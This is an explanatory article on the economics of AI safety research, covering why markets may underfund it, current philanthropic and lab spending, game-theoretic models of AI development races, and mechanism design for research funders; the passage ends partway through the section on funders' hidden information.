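# Incentives for AI safety research: paying researchers, regulating firms, and what works

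## Why might markets supply too little AI safety research, and how much is there now?

AI safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Capability research is meant to make the systems able to do more. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable systems and employ many of the people who study how to make them safe. Foundations, charities and government institutes pay for much of the other safety research.

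Economists have reasons to expect that companies left to themselves will do too little safety research, even if their managers mean well and understand the risks. If that is right, funders can try to change researchers' and companies' incentives with grants and prizes, and governments can try to do so with taxes, standards, liability and similar rules.

### Capability or safety?

Safety research and capability research compete for the same inputs. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power ("compute") among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, capability research advances the frontier, and safety research builds knowledge that lowers later danger.

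In practice, safety and capability research are harder to separate, and Gan allows for a case where safety work also advances capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. A test that finds where a model fails also helps its developer decide what to train next. Some critics go further. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* presents the view that ideas from the safety community played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, people concerned about safety may have helped start the competition they worry about. No experiment can test this historical claim, and the post presents it with considerable uncertainty.

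Counting safety research has the same problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title into safety, capabilities and other. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic, but the author concedes that Anthropic may just have started publishing more about its products. The method also counts a short blog post the same as a year's work.

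Because AI safety research is a loose category, anyone who funds it risks paying for safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains, or work of no use to safety, as progress on safety. The law professors Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, describe existing investment in safety as "paltry budgets and safety-washing initiatives". Arbel says that one difficulty of supporting safety through the tax code is telling real safety work from safetywashing.

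### Why a company might do too little

Markets might supply too little AI safety research because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. *Racing to Safety*, the later version of the same article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, argues that developers keep the rewards of powerful AI while the public carries the gravest risks: systemic failures, malicious use and loss of human control.

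Suppose a $10 million safety project would lower the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage from 1% to 0.9%. On average, it would save society 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, which is ten times its cost. But the developer's owners can lose no more than the $5 billion their business is worth, so the project would save them only 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million, on average. That is less than the project costs, so they would not fund it.

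That calculation holds even if the owners are careful and well informed. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay the full damages it might cause. The threat of having to pay therefore deters it too little.

The $5 billion figure is low for the largest developers today. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and a company with that much to lose would pay for the $10 million project out of self-interest. But its incentive would again fall short of the public benefit if the possible harm were larger. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would be a $1 trillion loss,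 and a developer with $81 billion at stake would take into account only about eight cents of every dollar of benefit from preventing it.

Even if a developer had to answer for all the harm it caused, its safety research would still have spillovers, which are benefits that others get without paying for them. If one company works out how to detect deception in a model and publishes the method, its rivals' systems become safer too, and the company earns nothing from that. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes basic safety science as a global public good, for which commercial incentives are often weaker than for product improvements, especially where the benefits are diffuse or far off. Schmidt Sciences is a funder making the case for its own programme, but the argument is standard economics.

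Spillovers explain only part of the imbalance between safety and capability research. Capability research also leaks to rivals, so from spillovers alone we would expect too little of both. The difference seems to be that a developer can build a capability gain into a product and charge for it, whereas much safety knowledge helps only once competitors adopt it.

Developers also race, because being first is worth so much that each gains from moving faster than all of them would choose together. The Stanford economist Charles Jones described this to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. Each lab expects the others to carry on even if it slows down, so it may as well race. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile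 with safety.

The delay a safety project causes can therefore be its largest cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A $10 million project that delays a launch by six weeks costs its developer far more than $10 million. Money and staff involve the same trade-off. UChicago Harris, presenting a model of the race by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, says that resources devoted to speed cannot also go to safety.

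That delay is also evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. Anthropic accepted the cost without a legal order and, by Amodei's account, without an incident to prompt it. Customers reward some kinds of safety too. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* cites Volvo, which built its brand on seat belts and reliability while its competitors focused on horsepower. Buyers will probably pay for safety they notice, such as a coding assistant that does not delete files. The shortage should be worst in research on rare and very large harms, where customers cannot tell from experience whether the work was good.

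### Designing the rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and works out the rules under which self-interested people would produce it. The principal, here a funder or regulator, sets the terms. The agent, here a researcher or company, does the work and knows more about it than the principal does.

Suppose a foundation offers to pay for the $10 million project. Only the developer knows whether the project would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points or by a hundredth of that, and whether it would have done the work anyway. Economists call this hidden information. After paying, the foundation also cannot easily tell a team that tried hard and found nothing from one that spent the year on something more saleable, a problem called hidden effort. Rules are incentive compatible if the agent (here, the developer) does best by telling the truth or doing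 what the principal (the foundation) asks. A bonus for every paper with "safety" in the title is not incentive compatible, because the agent does best by changing the titles.

Funders can pay for research in two broad ways. Push funding is support given before the work is done, such as grants, fellowships or donated compute. Pull funding is money promised for a result and paid only if it is achieved. Prizes are the familiar form. Another is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy, or top up the price of, a product that does not yet exist.

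Regulators can tax risky activity, subsidise safety work, set minimum standards, make developers liable for damage, require them to carry insurance, and order audits or disclosure. Governments are also large customers and can choose to buy only from suppliers that meet a safety test. AI Frontiers also suggests giving the safest firms prestige through public recognition. One hope is that such rules will lead to induced innovation, in which firms change what they invent in response to changes in prices or rules.

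### What funders and developers spend

The world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Funding has since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It recently granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, which is nearly as much as it committed to all of this work in 2024.

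Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists figures for the other philanthropic funders. Many of these figures are the compiler's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Public grant lists; own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no list of grants yet |
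| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Own statements; the 2026 target is no longer on its site |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 2026 is an upper limit and includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Own forecast; no results yet |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimate; private communication |
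| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Announced programme for 2025 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mixed |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some dollars twice, because funders give to one another. They also include training courses, policy work and events, so researchers receive less than these totals. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, but Manifund puts it at $409 million because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

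Governments provide less money. An opinion column in Mint says Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. It says the US equivalent has a budget of $10 million a year. Such agencies spend much of their effort testing models, although the British institute also hosts the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* says independent safety research in China has "basically no money", and blames rules on philanthropy more than lack of interest.

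The developers' joint effort is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a "$10 million+" initiative created in October 2023, was funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Forum is now spending what remains on narrow projects. Manifund lists more recent corporate pledges, including $5 million from Mercor, which sells AI training data, and compute from the chipmaker Nvidia for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia values the compute at $250 million over five years.

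Developers' internal spending on safety research probably matters more, but they disclose little of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the few official figures, Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The estimate covers one week at one company and relies on that company's own classification.

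The only count of safety staff at the AI companies comes from outside them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called investment in safety roles a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the numbers behind the column: about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though it is unclear whether the same definition applied at each company. Anthropic's figure will have risen since, because Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring and is now moving more than 100 others. Outside the companies, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of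 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy.

### Is it tens to hundreds of times more?

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that labs invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Public numbers allow a rough check of that claim. If safety took 6% of Anthropic's research compute and capability took all the rest, the ratio was about 16 to 1. Olson's count gives about 28 other employees for each one in safety.

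Both ratios are in the low tens, and both probably overstate the gap. The other employees include lawyers, accountants and sales staff, who do no capability research, and the 373 excludes engineers who work on safety part of the time. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety and is known for taking more interest in it than most labs, which could make the gap look smaller than it is. A ratio in the tens looks right for the large labs as a group. A ratio in the hundreds would require a safety share below 1%, which may well be true of xAI, with its two or three safety staff, but none of the disclosed figures shows it for the group.

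Philanthropy adds little compared with the money AI companies raise. Anthropic's share offering alone raised about 44 times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. This comparison is loose, since a company spends such proceeds over years and on many things. Growth rates may be more informative. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, while the philanthropic total slightly more than triples on these optimistic forecasts.

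None of this proves that there is too little safety research. A carmaker spends far more on making cars than on testing brakes, but that ratio doesn't show that the brakes are bad. Showing that spending on safety research is too low would require an estimate of what more of it would be worth.

### Jones's estimate of the right amount

Jones treats the problem as a choice between consuming now and surviving to consume later. A typical person splits their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of some years, a one-time catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen. The person should keep spending on risk reduction until the enjoyment given up today for one more dollar of it equals the value of the expected future life that dollar adds.

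That condition can be rearranged into a short formula. Let *s* be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *η* is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is *δ*, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. With a life valued at $10 million and American consumption at about $56,000 per person, *v* is around 180. Jones first uses cautious round numbers for effectiveness (0.01) and risk (1%). This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would be worthwhile.

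The full model replaces fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns, so each extra dollar buys less safety than the last. In the baseline case, the risk over ten years is 1%, and half of it would remain regardless of spending. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The optimum is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

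Estimates of how much to spend on AI safety depend heavily on the value placed on a life. A person whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of American output per person. If one accepts that valuation, even quite small risks justify large spending. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies much higher government spending on catastrophic risks, even without counting benefits to the far future.

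The size of the risk is also an assumption. Jones's 1% is lower than the median answers of 5% or 10% in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, but those answers are opinions rather than measurements. The weakest input is effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. The optimal share first rises with effectiveness, then falls because very effective spending removes most of the risk sooner. It is 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% at 50%, and 12.5% at 80%.

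According to Jones, the best policy is to spend nothing when the product of two terms is below one. The first term is the effectiveness of spending times the number of years, 0.5 × 10 in the baseline. The second is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Their product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, or the removable part of the risk five times smaller, the product would fall to 0.6 and optimal spending would be zero. It would also be zero if the overall risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

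To account for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn parameters, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The average depends on the ranges he chose. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that money cannot reduce it, can use the same model to argue for spending nothing.

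Safety effort achieves more in Gan's model, where the developer can move compute from customers to safety research, but the results depend just as much on the assumptions. The extra safety compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed risk of full-speed development.

Current spending is far too low if we use values near the middle of Jones's ranges. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson reports, and the $1.85 billion expected from philanthropy is about 0.6% of that. Developers do not publish their safety budgets in dollars, but those budgets would have to total around $300 billion to close the gap. However, Jones's figure covers all spending that lowers the risk, and research could use only a small part of that amount now. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own work and sees more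 promising projects than people to work on them.

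## Does competition between AI developers raise or lower spending on safety?

Economic models predict either result, depending on the type of harm. If an AI product makes everyday mistakes and the company selling it pays for them, competition gives the company a reason to spend more on safety. If the danger is a catastrophe that would ruin every company at once, competition rewards speed and draws resources away from safety. These results all come from mathematical models with assumed parameters, not from observing what AI companies do.

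### Everyday mistakes

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several rival firms that build products on it. For example, the firms might be travel agencies using the model to run their customer chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

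The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Every player anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game backwards. A firm's sales in stage 4 depend on its costs, including the cost of accidents. The firm can use this to work out how much safety training is worth paying for in stage 3 and what fee it would accept in stage 2. The provider can then work out in stage 1 how much it would earn from a safer model.

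A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = *a* + *b* / *N*ᵝ

Here *N* is the amount of safety training data behind the firm's product, *b* is the cost of mistakes before any extra training, and *β* is how quickly mistakes fall as the data grow. *a* is the cost of production and of the mistakes that no amount of data would remove. The provider's data count for less than the firm's own because they fit the firm's task less closely.

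The firm keeps adding data until the last piece costs as much as it saves. If doubling the data halves the mistakes (*β* = 1), the best amount is *N* = √(*bA*/*λ*), where *λ* is the price of another piece of data. Competition affects this choice through *A*, the profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes some customers from its rivals. The firm profits from those customers, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Competing firms therefore choose more safety than they would if they set the level together. With three firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, the formulas imply that each chooses about 29% more safety data than it would under a joint decision.

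Adding firms does not necessarily make products safer, because each new firm leaves the others with fewer sales, so a given improvement in safety saves each of them less. With the same assumed values, going from two firms to four lowers each firm's target level of safety by about an eighth. The provider's incentive grows as firms are added, because its safety work serves every client at once. With enough clients, the provider does all the safety training.

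The provider may still do too little safety work, because it earns only part of what that work is worth to clients. Its share depends on how well it bargains. Suppose it charges a flat subscription that captures half of the gain, and its data transfer to clients' tasks with a square-root discount (100 pieces count as 10). It then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. As long as clients make up the difference with their own training, the final products are just as safe, but each client pays separately for work the provider could have done once. If clients do no training of their own, the products can end up less safe because each client bargains alone, even though together they would be willing to pay for more safety work.

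Shifting part of the firms' existing liability to the provider would not solve this, because the provider would raise its fees to match and safety investment would stay the same. A legal minimum level of safety works better. It never reduces investment in the model, although a strict minimum could lead firms to abandon the technology.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, which would be hard to add to the model. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to use and fall along a smooth curve as training data grow, and that even untrained systems make mistakes that cost little relative to the business. Those assumptions suit bad legal advice from a chatbot, which an agency can count and pay for, but not a disaster that has never happened and could bankrupt the company responsible.

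In this model, too, safety spending rises with competition between the firms that use AI, rather than between the labs that develop it. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several AI providers and concludes that competition between them would lower their fees but leave safety investment unchanged. So even for everyday mistakes, the model gives little reason to think that more labs would mean more spending on safety.

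### Racing for a prize

Models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of being first can weaken developers' incentives to be safe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

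Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, even to a firm that is certain to win. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the catastrophe, so it expects to lose 80. If it stays in with a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects 0.25 × 60 − 80, or −65, which is better than dropping out. All the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave each of them at zero.

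Competitive pressure could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms' calls for industry-wide rules need not be public-minded restraint. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up by cutting safety.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Risk falls if there are fewer than a critical number, because each firm can use the extra resources to increase both safety and speed, and rises if there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with only a few labs. The critical number depends on the model's assumptions about prizes and dangers, and nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below it.

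### Does greater danger slow the race?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that a large enough danger can lead companies to slow down. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

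The result depends on four quantities. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability improves and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. Safety advances at speed *g*, where full-speed development is 1. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes, which the authors summarise as a single average for a race that starts level with safety. There are three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing course alone.
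- If the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

A firm that races instead of keeping level with safety gains 1 − *g* more capability in each period. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by only *α* − *β* for every unit of capability, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When the hazard is smaller than that net gain, both firms prefer racing together to restraint together, so no promise to slow down would hold. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full *α* per unit, so the hazard has to be larger before a firm would slow down alone.

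In the middle case, slowing down makes sense for a firm only if it can trust its rival to do the same. In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard, 0.9, falls between them. Two firms that start level with safety and both hold back forever each get a payoff of 0.40 per unit of initial profit, compared with about 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down against a rival that races regardless, lets it catch up and then resumes gets only 0.340. Firms can support mutual restraint if each keeps level with safety as long as the other does, and threatens to race forever if the other stops doing so.

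Restraint is easier to start early, and it can fail even when the hazard is high. If the leading firm is already far beyond what safety measures can handle, its existing systems will remain dangerous during a pause until those measures catch up. The firm may lose so much growth and face so much risk while it waits that it prefers to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh's results also suggest that safety research has a second benefit besides reducing the danger directly. When safety progresses faster, firms that stay level with it can still move quickly, so they lose less by holding back, and restraint becomes possible in more cases. But the firms in the model do not choose how much to spend on safety, so the results don't show whether competition would lead them to fund that progress.

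*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and coming second is worth almost nothing. If the leader's system causes global ruin, the follower suffers just as much, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, as the 80 did in the invented example above. A worse catastrophe therefore does not make anyone wait longer, and players deploy in more situations where the expected result is a loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not act as warnings, because the winner would still take everything.

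The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a firm can make disaster less likely by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger until its rival catches up. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, so a firm gains nothing by waiting. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts whether to cooperate, and a large enough danger makes cooperation stable.

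Tan's assumption seems too strong for today's labs. If a few months of delay give researchers time to make the next system safer, going first is more dangerous than waiting, and the harm from ruin no longer cancels out when a lab compares the two. But Tan's argument is still a good reason not to rely on fear alone, because a lab that believes its rivals are reckless and only weeks behind may see little benefit in its own caution.

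Tan proposes either making the player that deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage or having the winner share the prize with the loser. The liability would have to equal both players' combined loss. No company could pay that much after a global catastrophe, so the threat of liability would be a weaker deterrent (the judgment-proof problem). Sharing the prize does not require collecting damages after a disaster, but someone would have to persuade likely winners to agree to it in advance.

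### How much faster do competing labs go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three competing labs would get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and that a common rule on research would lengthen that period to 69 months. The paper is a preprint from November 2026, and its inputs are assumptions about a scenario rather than measurements.

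The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and reaching the end of the period a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

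Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts the danger of every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also adds danger, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. Gan combines the two effects into the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. At racing speed, that value is 8.3%.

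If the labs acted together, they would keep slowing down until another month was worth no more than the cost of waiting for their money, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A lab that races stops slowing down much sooner, at the point where

value of a month = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly cost of waiting. *κ*, the strength of the contest, is how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gains. With Gan's values, the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which rounds to 8.3%.

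The 0.75% comes from the shared hazard. A lab that speeds up endangers all three labs' stakes but counts only its own third of the total, so it acts as if the loss from waiting were three times as large. The 7.5% comes from the contest. A lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance at the prize, which benefits the lab but adds nothing to the industry's total.

Gan then removes the contest and the shared-hazard problem one at a time to see how much each contributes. The table shows the results and some other cases.

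| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| There is no contest, but each counts a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
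| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share. The common rule's 0.06% is close to a halt at first, but the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the 69 months, 0.06% of a lab's compute would be more than all the compute it had at the start. Compute might not grow that fast, because investors might stop paying for new data centres if labs had nearly stopped improving their models.

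Ending the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap is smaller if each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds. That change lowers the chance to 33%, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The contest and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. With only one of them, the race would be much slower.

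The split also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and the shared hazard explains more than half. A common rule would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%.

### What happens if labs have to do more safety research?

A regulator might require every lab to spend more on safety without limiting how fast it develops AI. Gan tests this by raising each lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. Most of that improvement comes from the common rule, which lowers the chance to 5.8% even when labs use only 5% of their compute for safety.

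The labs respond to the extra safety by speeding up, raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%, which is everything left after safety. This would leave no compute for serving customers, and it is possible only because the model ignores the revenue that customers bring in. A real lab would have to keep serving them, so it would probably speed up less.

Better safety research also leads labs to race faster, which cancels part of its benefit. Suppose each month of research produces 25% more knowledge. If labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Funders should expect some loss of this kind, though most of the benefit remains in these cases.

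These results call for a lot of caution. The 18 months, the three labs and the 75% chance of catastrophe all come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the model adds an estimate of how much slower the labs would go under other rules.

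The calculation has no solution if the stretch lasts less than about 13 months at full speed or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then makes labs settle on a 50% share. The median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites are below 12%. Gan argues that the model should use a higher number than general forecasts do, because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff happens, while those forecasts include futures where it does not. That is reasonable, but it also means that the results are relevant only to people who already think such a takeoff would be quite dangerous.

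The common rule is also not the best policy for society, because it maximises only the labs' combined payoff. It ignores everyone else's losses from a catastrophe and customers' gains from better models. The labs would choose such a slow pace out of self-interest if they could all commit to it.

### What the models imply for policy

The models differ on how much one careful lab can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals respond to a credible commitment to safety by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect depends on whether the rival is waiting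 for an opportunity to slow down or is determined to race. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small real test of whether other labs will use the time to catch up or to improve their own safety.

Mergers look helpful in the race models. In Gan's calculation, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government-backed developer that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private firms to be more careful, though it would also add a competitor.

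Letting companies coordinate has opposite effects on the two kinds of harm. In Gan's model, labs that coordinate become much more cautious. In Tsoy's model, firms that coordinate choose less safety training, because they no longer gain from taking each other's customers. An exemption from competition law should therefore cover agreements on the pace of dangerous research and leave companies competing on product reliability. Gan similarly distinguishes agreements on research pace and safety standards from agreements on prices or output.

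In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow down to the same pace as under a common rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would face all the danger its research added to the shared frontier. This works only if publication is complete and instant, since a delay gives the publisher a head start and secret research brings the race back. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without following the rules, and the only danger it includes is loss of control, not the harm that criminals could do with published methods. These omissions seem to make the result a weak argument for releasing the most capable models.

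Making progress visible to rivals is less drastic than publishing the research. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer it can hide, the more tempting this becomes. In the middle range of hazard, if the hazard never rises too far as the firms race ahead, they can sustain restraint only when the delay before a rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten this delay.

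Gan is less hopeful about oversight that does not limit the speed of research. In Gan's model, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on research. However, each lab in the model chooses one research share and keeps it, so it cannot respond if it sees another lab speeding up, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Real labs watch each other closely and change their plans, so being able to see each other's progress probably helps more than Gan's results suggest. It would help most where labs already want to slow down and fail to do so only because they do not trust one another.

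## What does mechanism design say about paying for research that is hard to measure?

A funder that pays generously for whatever it can measure may get less of the research it wants, because researchers shift effort away from work the funder cannot measure. A flat grant or salary is often better, though it leaves the funder with the harder job of choosing whom to support.

In the terms of mechanism design, the funder is the principal and the researchers are its agents. (The AI Security Institute's agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* applies the same theory to AI systems as the agents.)

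### What the funder does not know

Researchers know more than their funder about which ideas are promising. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and receives 40 proposals that would cost $1 million each. Ten of them are promising, and the researchers know which. If all 40 look equally good to the foundation, its ten grants will include 2.5 promising projects on average. Funding that is easy to get also attracts people with weaker ideas. If 40 more proposals arrive that are all weak but look just as good, the average falls to 1.25.

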